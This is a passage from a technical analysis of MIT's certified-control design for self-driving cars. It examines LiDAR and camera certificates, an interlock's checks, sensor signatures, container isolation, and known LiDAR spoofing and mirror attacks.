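| 20 m | 1.85 m | 1.2 m |
| 10 m | 0.9 m | 1.6 m |
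| 5 m | 0.5 m | 1.8 m |

A child 1 metre tall standing in the middle of the lane 10 metres ahead would be entirely below the covered region. The interlock could accept a certificate for driving on, because none of the required beams would touch the child.

Earlier certificates help rule out stationary objects near the car. The far end of the pyramid spans the full width of the lane and moves along it as the car drives. A stationary object now 10 metres ahead was once 40 metres ahead, and a certificate from that moment would have ruled it out if it was large enough. This argument needs an unbroken series of accepted certificates for the same lane. It does not cover an object that was already close when the car changed lanes, or a pedestrian who has just stepped off the pavement, the simplest case of the wider problem of moving road users.

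Widening the rectangle is impractical. To cover 3.7 metres at a distance of 10 metres, it would have to be 14.8 metres wide at 40 metres, and many of its outer beams would hit trees or parked cars before reaching that distance.

Changing the distance condition might be a better repair. A beam that leaves the lane through its side and then hits a parked car has crossed the lane without hitting anything, so the interlock could accept a nearer point if it lies outside the lane. But many of the beams needed to cover the space near the car end on the road surface, so the interlock would also need evidence of where the road is. That would require a new specification and a new proof.

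### Gaps between the sensor's rows

Even a perfect specification cannot require more points than the sensor supplies. The model car used a Velodyne Puck, which has 16 rows spaced 2 degrees apart and a range of 100 metres, according to Velodyne's data sheet *Puck* (2018). More expensive sensors can place their rows much closer together. Velodyne's *Ultra Puck* (2019) lists 32 rows with a smallest spacing of 0.33 degrees.

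| Distance | Between Puck rows | Between the closest Ultra Puck rows | Horizontal gap at the group's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 m | 0.13 m | 0.02 m | 0.035 m |
| 40 m | 1.4 m | 0.23 m | 0.38 m |
| 96 m | 3.4 m | 0.55 m | 0.9 m |

A child could fit between two rows of Puck beams at 40 metres, and a car could at 96 metres. Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their horizontal limit would establish the absence of a car at 96 metres, but this accounts only for the car's width. If the Puck is level and 1.5 metres above a flat road, the beam 1 degree below the horizontal reaches the road after 86 metres, and the next beam up is 3.2 metres above the road at 96 metres, so neither would hit an ordinary car there.

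Thin horizontal objects are particularly hard to detect. Richmond's example is the arm of a parking barrier, which may lie between two rows and be invisible to the sensor. She considered this kind of limitation inherent to LiDAR-based cars unless the hardware improved in ways she did not anticipate. Given the Ultra Puck's figures, much of the problem was probably specific to the sensor on the model car.

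### Beams that return nothing, or return twice

A certificate needs beams returned from beyond the stopping distance, and an empty road may not provide them. Suppose a level Puck is 2 metres above a flat, open road and the car needs 40 metres to stop. The beam 3 degrees below the horizontal reaches the road after 38 metres, which is too close. The beam 1 degree below would reach it after 115 metres, outside the sensor's range. The beams above the horizontal go into the sky. The controller would have no points to submit, so the car would have to brake although nothing was in its way.

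The interlock cannot count a missing return as clear space, because a dark surface may reflect too little light for the sensor to detect. A sensor can also report a missing return in a misleading form. The *M8 Sensor User Guide*, which covers a different LiDAR, describes return values of 0 when the sensor detects no pulse. If a program turned such a value into a point at distance zero, the interlock's projection would fail with the division error described earlier.

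A laser beam is also wider than the line in the proof. Velodyne's *Envelope VLP-16* (2014), a technical drawing of the Puck, gives a spread of about 3 milliradians horizontally and 1.5 vertically, which makes a spot about 12 centimetres wide and 6 centimetres tall at 40 metres. RoboSense's *RS-Bpearl User Manual* explains that a beam's spot can hit several targets, so one pulse can produce several returns.

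Part of a pulse might hit a thin branch while the rest continued to a wall behind it. Velodyne (2015) lists dual returns among the Puck's features, so the sensor could report both distances. If the controller sent only the farther one, the certificate would contain a point beyond the branch, although the branch was in the beam's path.

The sensor could prevent this by signing all the returns from a pulse as one reading, so that the interlock could check the nearest one. But a snowflake can also cause the nearer return, and rejecting every such pulse would make the interlock less tolerant of snow. The designer would have to choose between detecting thin branches and driving in bad weather.

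### A paper bag and a rock

LiDAR points show an obstacle's size and shape, but not how dangerous it is. A paper bag and a falling rock of the same size leave the same gap in a certificate, and the interlock rejects both, so the car may brake sharply for a bag. Richmond gives an example of the opposite error, a shower of small stones that looks like snow. If the controller filters out the stones and the remaining points are dense enough, the interlock accepts the certificate.

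Several scans might distinguish a bag from a falling rock, because the bag flutters while the rock falls quickly and keeps its shape. Richmond suggests that the controller could include this evidence in the certificate, so that the interlock would not have to store past scans. LiDAR also measures how strongly a surface reflects, but the group did not use this information.

### Which faults are repairable

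| Problem | Repair | Effect on the interlock |
|---|---|---|
| Both rows deviate | Count the deviation twice in the requirement | None |
| Missing rows | Require a non-empty row for every height | A short extra test |
| Limits supplied by the controller | Use fixed values or trusted measurements | Different inputs |
| Narrow region near the car | Cover the whole lane, including the space near the car | New specification and proof |
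| Thin or slanted objects | Require denser points | Stricter limits, if the sensor can meet them |
| Wide gaps between rows | Use a finer sensor | None, or stricter limits |
| Paper bag or rock | Add evidence over time | More complex check |

With the first three repairs, an accepted certificate supports a narrower claim than the published one. If the sensor works correctly and every object in a beam's path produces the return that the sensor reports, then no obstacle inside the pyramid fills an upright rectangle larger than the corrected limits, but the certificate proves nothing about the space outside the pyramid.

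Jackson and colleagues argue that the physical limitations weaken the safety property without making it less credible. The interlock still guarantees the properties it checks, even if those properties rule out fewer dangers than one would like. They add that if a designer found a way to detect a wider range of obstacles, the argument for that method could presumably be turned into a certificate. If it could not, they would doubt the method itself.

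This is a good answer for thin poles and widely spaced rows, where the engineers can state in advance which objects the certificate does not rule out. It does not work for the missing rows or the undercounted deviation, because the published claim is false in those cases. These mistakes are easy to correct, but they occurred in a specification of only six conditions, and the proof of the code did not detect them. The reasoning from the certificate's numbers to the road therefore needs the same scrutiny as the code, preferably with a machine-checked proof that includes the obstacle, the beams and the shape of the lane.

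## Certificates for lane lines seen by a camera

The LiDAR certificate can show that a stretch of road is clear, but on a bend the interlock also needs the lane's position. Lane lines are flat paint, so the main controller usually finds them with a camera. The MIT group designed a second certificate in which the main controller submits a camera image as evidence that it has located the lane lines correctly.

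### Why an image is weaker evidence

Unlike a LiDAR point, a single pixel gives no distance. A white pixel could come from paint, a white van or sunlight on a wet road. Only a pattern of many pixels can identify a lane line, so the interlock has to do some image processing of its own.

Jackson and colleagues consider the camera certificate inherently less trustworthy than one based on LiDAR, because a painted line marks a lane only by convention, while an obstacle physically blocks the car. Even a correctly recognised pattern can belong to the wrong lane, since the lines of an oncoming lane can be just as parallel and well painted as those of the correct one.

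### What the certificate contains

The certificate has four parts:

- a signed camera image
- two curves that describe the left and right lane lines as seen from above
- a matrix, which is a table of numbers that converts positions in this bird's-eye view into positions in the image
- thresholds for picking out bright pixels and sharp edges

Each curve is a second-degree polynomial. The left one has the form

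*L*(*i*) = *ai*² + *bi* + *c*

where *i* is the distance ahead of the car and *L*(*i*) is the line's distance from the left side of the bird's-eye view. The number *c* sets where the line starts, *b* sets its direction and *a* sets how sharply it bends. For a bend with a radius of 500 metres, *a* is about 1/(2 × 500) = 0.001, so the line moves 1.6 metres sideways over the first 40 metres.

The bird's-eye view makes the lane easy to measure because the lines of a straight lane stay parallel, whereas in the camera image they converge towards the horizon.

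### The geometric test

The interlock first tests whether the two curves could be the edges of one lane. It measures the perpendicular distance from points along the left curve to the right curve. These distances must be nearly constant, and their average must be close to the standard lane width, which is 12 feet (3.66 metres) on a US freeway.

The lane's width has to be measured perpendicular to its lines because roads bend. Where a 3.66-metre lane runs at 30 degrees to the car's direction, its lines are 4.2 metres apart when measured straight across the camera's view.

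### The conformance test

Two curves can pass the geometric test without matching anything on the road, so the interlock also compares them with the image:

1. It marks every pixel that is brighter than a threshold or lies on a sharp change in brightness.
2. It uses the matrix to convert both curves from the bird's-eye view to the camera's view.
3. It builds a filter for each curve, with positive weights along the line and negative weights elsewhere. A slight blur allows for small errors, and the bottom of the filter counts most because it covers the road closest to the car.
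4. It slides each filter over its own half of the marked image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the results. The highest score must occur on the proposed line and must exceed a fixed minimum.

A filter three pixels wide, with weights of −1, 2 and −1, shows why the negative weights matter. Marked pixels count as 1 and all others as 0.

| Pixels under the filter | Meaning | Score |
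|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | Thin line in the right place | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | Thin line one pixel too far right | −1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | Wide bright patch | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | No mark | 0 |

Only a thin line in the right place scores well. A white van or a sunlit stretch of road may be bright enough to pass the first step, but it is too wide to match the filter.

### A matrix and thresholds from the untrusted controller

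The main controller supplies the matrix, which weakens the geometric test. Parallel lines on a flat road meet at the horizon in a camera image. If the matrix places the horizon where two straight marks in the image would meet, those marks become parallel in the bird's-eye view. Their spacing depends on the camera height the matrix assumes, since doubling the height doubles every distance. A faulty controller could therefore make almost any two straight marks look like the edges of a 12-foot lane. The marks would still have to pass the conformance test, but that test shows only that they exist.

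The group's first interlock used a fixed matrix, which avoids this problem, and an extra filter for dotted lines. But Jackson and colleagues found it less robust on curvy roads and when the camera angle varied. With a fixed matrix, a small tilt of the camera can cause a large error. If the camera is 1.2 metres above a flat road, a point 40 metres ahead appears 1.7 degrees below the horizontal. If braking tips the camera down by 1 degree, that point appears only 0.7 degrees below, and a fixed matrix places it about 96 metres away. The lane then seems to be 8.8 metres wide at that point but only 4.3 metres wide 10 metres ahead, so a good lane fails the test.

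As a compromise, the interlock could store the camera's height and lens properties and accept only matrices that match them. It would also need a trusted measurement of the camera's tilt, because even 1 degree makes a large difference.

The thresholds are less dangerous. Setting them so low that the whole image is marked would not help a faulty controller, because the negative weights would cancel the positive ones. But the controller could choose thresholds that make a tyre track or a seam in the tarmac stand out as a thin line, so the interlock should limit them too. In the tests on recorded driving, the group used constant thresholds because it could not find suitable values in the recordings.

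### Tests on recordings, tape and a barrier

The MIT group's main test used openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that can keep a car in its lane and control its distance from traffic ahead. *Finding Property Violations through Network Falsification* reports that the neural network openpilot relies on can violate safety properties in ways that lead to crashes. The group ran its interlock on recordings from the comma2k19 dataset, which includes ordinary streets and a rainy night.

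The interlock detected failures in openpilot's lane detection in "several instances". Some errors were hard to see in the camera image but obvious from above. Openpilot corrected itself within a few seconds each time, but a few seconds can be too long. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and pointing 2 degrees off course drifts 0.7 metres sideways every second. If it is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the middle of a 12-foot lane, it crosses the line after about 1.3 seconds.

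Jackson and colleagues report that the interlock was right in most cases, but they do not give the number of images, missed errors or false alarms. The test shows that simple image processing can catch real mistakes by a neural network, but not how often a car with this interlock would brake unnecessarily.

The second test used the model racecar, with coloured tape on the floor as lane lines and a basic program to detect them. The researchers added tape in the wrong places until the program reported false lines, and the interlock rejected those lines every time. Chow's thesis also gives examples of the camera and LiDAR interlocks detecting and mitigating unsafe situations.

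The third test used a single image from an online video in which a Tesla on Autopilot nearly hit a concrete barrier. The car's software had presumably mistaken a strip of reflected sunlight along the barrier for a lane line. The resulting pair of lines failed the geometric test. Jackson and colleagues expect their tests to catch most such errors, but they acknowledge that a similar strip could pass.

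### Size, speed and the missing proof

The camera interlock is larger and slower than the LiDAR one:

| | LiDAR certificate | Camera certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size | 3 kB | 45 kB |
| Time per check, according to the 2020 draft | Tens of milliseconds | 180 ms |
| Interlock code | 32 lines | 325 lines |
| Controller code | 2,162 lines | 1,072 lines |
| Proof of the interlock's code | By hand | None |

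At 20 metres per second, a car travels 3.6 metres during one 180-millisecond check. Jackson and colleagues concede that the check is too slow for a production car, but they expect optimisation and better image compression to make it fast enough. That seems reasonable, since keeping up with a camera that delivers 20 images per second would require a check about four times as fast.

The basic controller that detected the tape has only about three times as much code as the interlock. Openpilot's lane-finding network, by contrast, has around 26 convolutional and 7 fully connected layers. The interlock mostly does standard matrix calculations, so its code should be much easier to verify.

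Such a proof would establish less than the LiDAR proof does. It could show that the program computes the scores correctly and compares them with the right limits, but not that a high score means the lane line is real. The LiDAR argument uses geometry to infer from the numbers that no obstacle is present, and there is no comparable theorem for lane lines. Linking high scores to real lane lines would need evidence from many roads, including how often other marks pass the test.

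### Hidden and faded lines

The interlock rejected some certificates because the lines were hard to see. In some recordings, cars queuing at traffic lights covered the lines. In another, the right-hand line was so faded that its score fell below the minimum. Combining evidence from several control cycles would not help where the paint has worn away.

Jackson and colleagues reply that certified control exposes this problem but doesn't cause it. They say that self-driving cars may need better road markings, and that a designer willing to rely on faint lines can relax the test. This is partly right, but a lower minimum score also lets more false lines through. Human drivers also manage on roads with no lines, where this certificate could never succeed.

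A car could sometimes keep driving after a lane certificate failed. The *Synergistic Simplex* interlock, for example, relies on lane positions from an unverified neural network. If it required a lane certificate, it could use those positions when the certificate passed and otherwise treat nearby obstacles as if they were in the car's lane. A faded line would then cause some unnecessary braking near obstacles, but the car could still drive on a clear road.

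### Adding LiDAR points on the lane lines

The barrier example shows a basic weakness of camera evidence. A strip at half the camera's height looks the same as a line on the ground twice as far away and twice as far to the side. A strip that runs along a straight road therefore looks like a parallel line on the ground. Only the spacing can reveal the mistake, and sometimes the spacing is right. For a camera 1.2 metres high in the middle of a 12-foot lane, a bright strip 0.3 metres up a barrier and 1.37 metres to the right looks exactly like the lane's right-hand line.

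The group's third certificate addresses this by adding LiDAR points that lie on the proposed lane lines. The interlock checks that the points match the lines and are close to the ground plane, a flat surface that represents the road.

The main controller has to match positions in the image to LiDAR points. Most positions fall between the sensor's widely spaced rows, so Richmond's program works out where each row crosses the image and uses only the places where a row meets a lane line. If the 16-row sensor were 2 metres above a flat road, at most seven rows would reach the road within 40 metres, so each lane line would have at most seven points over that distance.

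Richmond's program also treats the camera and the LiDAR as if they were in the same place. She considered this a fair approximation, but it could matter on a full-size car. Suppose the LiDAR is 0.3 metres above a camera that is 1.2 metres from the road. A laser beam parallel to the camera's line of sight to a point on the lane line 10 metres ahead would reach the road at 12.5 metres, almost half a metre outside the line. If there were a barrier beside the lane, the beam might hit that instead of the road.

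To imitate the Tesla incident, the researchers put one line of tape on the floor and raised the other on a table and the backs of laptops. In the car's camera image, the two lines looked like an ordinary lane. The interlock rejected the certificate because the LiDAR points on the raised tape were not on the ground plane.

### Evidence for the ground plane

This result depends on having the right ground plane, which the main controller supplies using random sample consensus, or RANSAC. The controller picks three LiDAR points at random and counts how many other points lie close to the plane through them. After repeating this many times, it keeps the plane with the most points near it. It considers only planes that are low and roughly horizontal, because otherwise it might choose a wall.

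An error in the ground plane can defeat the check, because two parallel lines always lie in a common plane, even if one is higher than the other. In the barrier example, a plane tilted by 5.4 degrees would contain both the real left-hand line and the strip on the barrier. Richmond gives 14 degrees as an example of a tilt limit, so this plane could pass as the ground, and the interlock would then accept the false lane.

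In the raised-tape test, the interlock had no evidence for the plane, so the RANSAC program was part of the trusted base. Moving that program into the interlock would not help much. Jackson and colleagues consider the program too complex to verify easily, and it needs the whole LiDAR scan, which the interlock does not receive. In 2021 they hoped to have the controller prove its plane with a few low-lying points. Richmond had already built a version of this in her 2020 thesis, though not in time for the raised-tape test.

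Richmond's *ground-plane subcertificate* contains some points from the sensor's lowest row and a dense patch of points, about half a metre square, from elsewhere on the plane. The interlock checks that the plane is low and nearly horizontal, that the low points come from the lowest row, and that all the points lie on the plane. She argues that a false plane would rarely pass, because it would have to contain most of the low points and a dense flat patch. One exception would be a lorry carrying a billboard slanted at the right angle. A production interlock could also reject a plane that differed sharply from earlier ones.

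However, the conditions she lists do not require the low points to be spread across the lane. With a sensor 2 metres above the road, about 70 points in the lowest row would lie within 10 centimetres of the tilted plane in the barrier example, all of them near the left-hand line. The controller could submit those points with a patch of road beside them. The false plane would pass if the interlock accepted that many points and allowed a 10-centimetre error, the tolerance in Richmond's RANSAC program. Requiring low points at both edges of the lane would fix this, because the plane is about 34 centimetres above the road at the right-hand edge.

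Richmond tested the subcertificate on one LiDAR scan. The interlock accepted a valid subcertificate and rejected two invalid ones, one with low points off the plane and one with too few low points. A valid subcertificate took about a millisecond to check but sometimes more than 20 seconds to generate. Generation can be slow because RANSAC relies on randomly drawing three points that are all on the ground. If a fifth of the points are on the ground, only 1 draw in 125 succeeds.

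The method also fails on hilly or uneven roads. Richmond considers this a severe limitation, because on flat ground the interlock could simply use a fixed plane based on the sensor's height and orientation.

The group's next design, described in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars* (Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, 2021), was closer to that simple solution. The controller uses both camera and LiDAR data to interpret the scene, but its certificate contains only LiDAR points, because they have a direct physical meaning. The controller labels the points that it classifies as road or pavement, and the interlock checks that each of them is at ground level. The certificate no longer has to prove a plane, but it also no longer provides evidence about lane lines.

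### Certificates that an estimate is optimal

Other research produces evidence for perception software's estimates, such as the position of an object or a plane. Space Daily's *Making self driving cars safer through keener robot perception* describes work by Heng Yang and Luca Carlone at MIT on algorithms with certified accuracy. Such an algorithm can return an estimate with a proof that no other estimate fits the measurements better.

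As a simplified example, suppose a program has to estimate the height of the road from four readings: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 3 metres. The last reading comes from a lorry. To limit the effect of such outliers, the penalty for each reading is the square of its distance from the estimate, capped at 1. An estimate of 0.1 metres has a total penalty of 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 1 = 1.02. An estimate of 3 metres has a total penalty of 3, but any small change increases it, so a program that improves its estimate step by step could get stuck there.

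A short argument proves that 0.1 metres is the best estimate:

1. No height is within 1 metre of both the 3-metre reading and any of the others.
2. If the estimate is within 1 metre of the 3-metre reading, the other three cost 1 each, so the total is at least 3.
3. Otherwise, the 3-metre reading costs 1. The other three cost at least 0.02 together, because the sum of their squared distances is smallest at their average, 0.1 metres.

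So no estimate can have a cost below 1.02. For realistic problems, the algorithm can obtain such a lower bound by solving an easier version of the problem whose minimum cost is never higher than the original's. If the bound equals the cost of the algorithm's estimate, that estimate is optimal. Like the witness of a certifying algorithm, the bound can be much simpler to check than the estimate is to find.

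An optimal estimate can still be wrong about the road. If three readings came from the lorry and only one from the road, the best estimate would be the lorry's height. Richmond's indoor scans had the same problem, because the walls formed more prominent planes than the floor. A proof of optimality for the plane with the most points could have certified a wall. The interlock would still need separate evidence that the plane was the ground. It would also need the whole scan to confirm that the controller had not left out points that favoured another plane.

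## Signed sensor data and isolation from a faulty or hostile controller

The sensor has to sign the readings in a certificate because they pass through the untrusted main controller. Otherwise, the controller could change a LiDAR point's distance from 8 metres to 80, and the interlock could not detect the change. The signatures are meant to work even against a hostile controller, such as one an attacker has taken over through the car's internet connection.

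### Signatures, timestamps and keys

In the simplest scheme that Richmond tested, the sensor and the interlock share a secret number *s* that the controller does not know. For a LiDAR point *p* measured at time *t*, the sensor sends

*t*, *p*, *H*(*p* ‖ *t* ‖ *s*)

The symbol ‖ means joining data end to end. *H* is a cryptographic hash function, which turns its input into a short code. Any change to the input produces an unrelated code, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the code. The interlock joins the point and time it received to its own copy of *s*, computes the hash and compares the result with the code that came with them. A controller that altered the point or the time would need *s* to produce a matching code.

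The secret in Richmond's test has 120 bits, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶ possible values. She calculates how long a controller would need to try them all by sending guesses to the interlock. The controller could test guesses faster on its own computer, against one genuine signature, but trying every value at a trillion guesses per second would still take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years.

In a public-key scheme, the sensor signs its readings with a private key, and the interlock checks the signatures with a public key that cannot create them. An attacker who reads the interlock's memory therefore cannot forge readings, whereas a shared secret key would let them do so.

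The signature has to cover the time of the reading as well as the reading itself. Otherwise, the controller could replay a genuine image of an empty road after the road had filled with traffic. The interlock also needs a clock synchronized with the sensor's. If the controller could adjust either clock, it could make old readings look new.

The keys must travel by a path that the controller cannot interfere with. If the sensor sent its public key through the controller, the controller could substitute its own key and then sign any data. Richmond assumes that the sensor and the interlock have no two-way link, so the manufacturer has to install the shared secret in both when it assembles the car. With a two-way link, they could use a key exchange to agree on a secret without transmitting it, and could replace the secret after a breach.

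### Four faults in the camera prototype

Jackson and colleagues built these protections into a prototype of the camera certificate, which consists of a sensor, a controller, an interlock and actuators. At startup, the sensor generates a private key and sends the matching public key to the interlock over a one-time direct connection. The sensor then picks dashcam images at random, timestamps and signs them, and sends them to the controller.

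The interlock checks the signature on each image. It also requires the image to be newer than any it has already received and no more than 0.8 seconds old. It then runs the lane-line tests and sends the actuators a command to continue or stop. The timeout for missing certificates is also 0.8 seconds.

The group wrote four faulty controllers to test this:

| Simulated fault | Check that detects it |
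|---|---|
| Proposes wrong lane lines | Lane-line tests |
| Alters the image or its timestamp | Signature |
| Sends stale images | Age limit and order of timestamps |
| Sends nothing | Timeout |

The interlock detected all four faults, which shows that each check works against the fault it was designed for. The images came from a stored set rather than a moving car, so the test does not show whether the time limits are short enough for driving.

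### The cost of delay

The earlier figure of 16 metres of extra travel at 20 metres per second counts only the timeout. The age limit can double it:

1. The camera takes an image.
2. The controller submits it almost 0.8 seconds later, and the interlock accepts it.
3. The controller then stops sending certificates.
4. After another 0.8 seconds, the interlock sends the stop command.

By then, the car has travelled 32 metres since the camera took the image. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 40 metres, so the car stops 72 metres from where it last had evidence. The interlock could halve the delay by starting its timer at the image's timestamp instead of the certificate's arrival.

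A controller could also send a steady stream of images, each almost 0.8 seconds old. Every image would be newer than the one before, so the interlock would accept them all. A car pointing 2 degrees off course would drift more than half a metre sideways before the images showed it. A shorter age limit would reduce the drift, but the controller still needs enough time to find the lane lines and build the certificate.

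The interlock should also subtract the distance the car has travelled since each LiDAR reading. If the car has moved 16 metres in the 0.8 seconds since a reading, a surface that was 50 metres ahead is now only 34 metres ahead, which is less than the car's stopping distance of 40 metres. Richmond expected that the age limit for LiDAR points could be fairly lenient because a car's surroundings rarely change quickly, but that reasoning leaves out the car's own motion.

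### Isolating the components

Signatures do not stop a hostile controller from attacking the interlock directly, for instance by overwriting its memory, or from sending commands straight to the actuators. The group therefore ran each component of the camera prototype in its own Docker container, a sealed-off environment for a program, and created a separate network for each pair of components that had to communicate. The controller has no reason to communicate with the actuators, so it needs no network that reaches them.

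Separate networks also keep outsiders from flooding the interlock with messages. In Richmond's design, the interlock has no internet connection and accepts messages only from the controller.

Jackson and colleagues considered virtual machines and separate hardware, which isolate programs more strongly, but chose Docker for its performance and portability. Containers on one computer share the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a fault there could break the isolation between them. Linux and Docker are therefore part of the trusted base, and they are far larger than the interlock's 325 lines of code. The containers also share a processor, so a controller that used too much processor time might slow the interlock until it could not send a stop command in time. A production car would probably need a separate processor for the interlock, or a verified kernel such as seL4.

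### The load of signing LiDAR points

Richmond and three other students timed four signature schemes on 100 LiDAR points, using a 2017 laptop. Ed25519, RSA and DSS are public-key schemes. The last column shows the signing time scaled up to a full scan.

| Scheme | Sign 100 points | Sign and verify 100 points | Sign 25,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-secret hash | 0.6 ms | 1.4 ms | 0.16 s |
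| Ed25519 | 5.6 ms | 18.1 ms | 1.4 s |
| RSA | 501.8 ms | 506.1 ms | 125 s |
| DSS | 296.9 ms | 805.5 ms | 74 s |

They chose 100 points because an average certificate contains about 70. Because the sensor delivers a scan every 50 milliseconds, Richmond concluded that the shared-secret hash and Ed25519 were fast enough.

This holds for the interlock, which verifies only the points in the certificate, but not for the sensor. The controller selects points after the sensor has sent them, so the sensor has to sign all of them. At 25,000 points every 50 milliseconds, it has to produce 500,000 signatures per second. On the laptop, even the shared-secret hash would take three times the available time, and Ed25519 would take 28 times the available time.

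A dedicated chip in the sensor could be much faster than a laptop program. IETF's *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)*, the internet standard that defines Ed25519, includes test cases for such an implementation. But each Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes, so signing every point would also add 32 megabytes of data per second.

The MIT group did not build LiDAR signing into its model car. The timing tests used a simulated sensor, which either generated random points or replayed the car's recorded readings. The simulated controller selected points at random, and the interlock checked only their signatures. Jackson and colleagues did not expect authentication to be a problem, because the interlock can check each point separately.

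### One signature for a whole scan

A hash tree would let the sensor sign each scan only once. For a scan with four points, *A* to *D*, the sensor would build the tree as follows:

1. It hashes each point, which gives *h*(*A*), *h*(*B*), *h*(*C*) and *h*(*D*).
2. It joins the first two hashes and hashes the result to get *h*(*AB*). It does the same with the other two to get *h*(*CD*).
3. It joins *h*(*AB*) and *h*(*CD*) and hashes them to get the root.
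4. It signs the root, together with the time.

To submit point *C*, the controller sends *C*, *h*(*D*), *h*(*AB*) and the signed root. The interlock hashes *C*, combines the result with *h*(*D*) to get *h*(*CD*), and combines that with *h*(*AB*). If the result matches the signed root, *C* was part of the scan. An altered point would produce a different root.

A scan of 25,000 points needs a hash tree with 15 levels above the points' hashes, because 2¹⁵ is 32,768. Each point in the certificate comes with up to 15 hashes of 32 bytes, so 70 points could add as much as 34 kilobytes to a certificate that now averages 3 kilobytes. The sensor computes about 50,000 hashes and one signature per scan. At the laptop's speed, that work would take about 0.3 seconds, which is less than a quarter of the time for separate Ed25519 signatures but twice the time for shared-secret hashes. A hash tree is therefore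 useful mainly to a designer who wants a public-key scheme.

Signing whole scans also prevents the controller from mixing points from different scans. Suppose a pedestrian half a metre wide crosses the lane at 1.5 metres per second, and the interlock accepts points up to 0.8 seconds old. The pedestrian moves 1.2 metres in that time, so the controller could take the points for each part of the lane from a scan in which the pedestrian was somewhere else. Every point would be genuine and recent, but together they would show an empty lane although the pedestrian had never left it. The interlock can prevent this by requiring all the points to come from one signed scan, but a correctly working controller could then no longer use a second scan to fill the gaps left by snowflakes.

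### Authentication in today's cars

Carmakers already have ways to authenticate data inside a car. AUTOSAR, a widely used standard for car software, includes a scheme that adds an authentication code and a freshness value to messages between a car's computers. The MIPI Alliance, an industry body that standardises camera connections, has published security specifications for automotive image sensors. Researchers have also proposed marking LiDAR scans with a hidden, fragile watermark that tampering would destroy.

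Such schemes can protect data on its way from a sensor to the computer that processes it, but in certified control that computer is the untrusted main controller. If the controller held a shared key for checking the sensor's messages, it could use the same key to forge readings for the interlock. The interlock would need either a key shared only with the sensor or a public-key signature that stays attached to each reading.

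### Genuine signatures on false readings

A signature proves which sensor a reading came from, but not that the reading is true. A LiDAR calculates distance from the light that reaches it, so if that light is misleading, the sensor signs a false distance. Richmond excludes such physical attacks from her threat model, giving reflective surfaces placed on the road as an example.

In a spoofing attack, someone aims a laser at the sensor to add false points or remove real ones. The first such attacks could add a few hundred points. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), later ones can alter 99% of the points in an 83-degree sector, or remove almost all the points in an 80-degree sector. A lane 3.6 metres wide spans only about 5 degrees at a distance of 40 metres.

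Most of these results came from controlled settings, where aiming the laser is easier than on a road. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a system that automatically tracks and aims at the LiDAR on a moving car. They report that their method of removing objects from the LiDAR's scans can work even against recent sensors with pulse fingerprinting, a feature that helps a LiDAR recognise its own pulses. *ATLAS* (2026) uses removal rates measured in physical experiments to simulate such attacks on 195 recorded drives. It also examines how false readings build up in perception software that retains earlier scans. The MIT interlock does not retain earlier scans, so false readings can affect its decision only while they are recent enough to submit.

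Removing an object from the LiDAR scan can cause a crash in an ordinary design. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on car sensors, describes how the LiDAR software misses the object, the combined perception system also misses it if it relies mainly on LiDAR, and the planner then steers the car into it. The LiDAR certificate interrupts this sequence because the interlock does not treat missing points as clear space, but it does not protect against false distant points.

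| Effect on the scan | Effect on the LiDAR certificate |
|---|---|
| Real points disappear | A wide enough gap makes the check fail, and the car brakes |
| False points appear nearby | The points are too close, or leaving them out creates a gap, and the car brakes |
| False distant points replace those on an obstacle | The check can succeed, and the car may hit the obstacle |

An attacker can therefore easily make the car stop, but needs more control over the false readings to make it crash.

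A mirror can produce false distant points without a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how mirrors can hide real objects and create convincing false ones. Suppose a mirror on an obstacle 20 metres ahead deflects a pulse to a wall 30 metres to the side. The pulse travels 50 metres to the wall and returns by the same route, so the sensor reports a point 50 metres straight ahead. That point passes a check for a stopping distance of 40 metres. Wet roads, glass and metal can also cause false reflections without an attacker.

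Other attacks target the sensor's electronics instead of its light. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated using electromagnetic interference to manipulate a LiDAR's output. If the interference changes a reading before the sensor signs it, the signature will still be valid.

### Misleading selections of true readings

The controller can also mislead the interlock with genuine, accurate readings by sending only those that support its proposal. In the earlier example of a trailer loaded with pipes, it could submit only the LiDAR points from pulses that passed through the open pipes. Jackson and colleagues admit that certified control makes this problem worse in one respect, because a hostile controller could look for such opportunities. They doubt that such an attack would be very effective.

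A controller that chooses the beam directions can avoid the pipe walls every time. If the pipes are 30 centimetres across with walls 1 centimetre thick, the walls cover about a tenth of the stack when seen from behind. If the interlock fixed 50 beam directions in advance instead, all 50 beams would miss the walls only about 0.5% of the time, assuming the beams are independent.

The group suggested requiring more points, but this would do little to detect the pipes themselves, because a pipe wall 1 centimetre thick leaves a gap between points far smaller than any practical limit. Requiring points across the whole lane, as the later LiDAR certificate does, should work better, because the trailer's wheels and bed would block the lower beams when it first came within the stopping distance, and the interlock would reject the certificate.

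If the interlock instead read the chosen points from its own sensor, as the group suggested in 2021, the controller could not alter the readings or delay them until they were stale. The controller could still direct the interlock to the open pipes, although a path that is clear from one sensor may be blocked from another.

An interlock with its own sensor could also check some directions at random. In snow, some of its beams would hit snowflakes, so the interlock would need a threshold for how many near points to tolerate. Having to choose such a threshold is what makes a conventional monitor unreliable in snow.

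## Moving traffic and the response to a failed check

The certificates the MIT group built describe the road at a single moment. A LiDAR certificate can show that the lane is clear out to the stopping distance, but a second later a pedestrian can step into the lane or an oncoming car can cross the centre line.

Without assumptions about how other people behave, a certificate would have to cover a very large area. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it stops in 4 seconds and 40 metres. A pedestrian moving at 2 metres per second covers 8 metres in that time, so the clear area would have to extend 8 metres to each side at its far end. An oncoming driver who keeps going at 20 metres per second covers 80 metres, so the lane would have to be clear for 120 metres. Few city streets would meet these conditions. A usable certificate therefore needs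 evidence of where other road users are and how fast they are moving, and a rule about what they might do next.

### The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance

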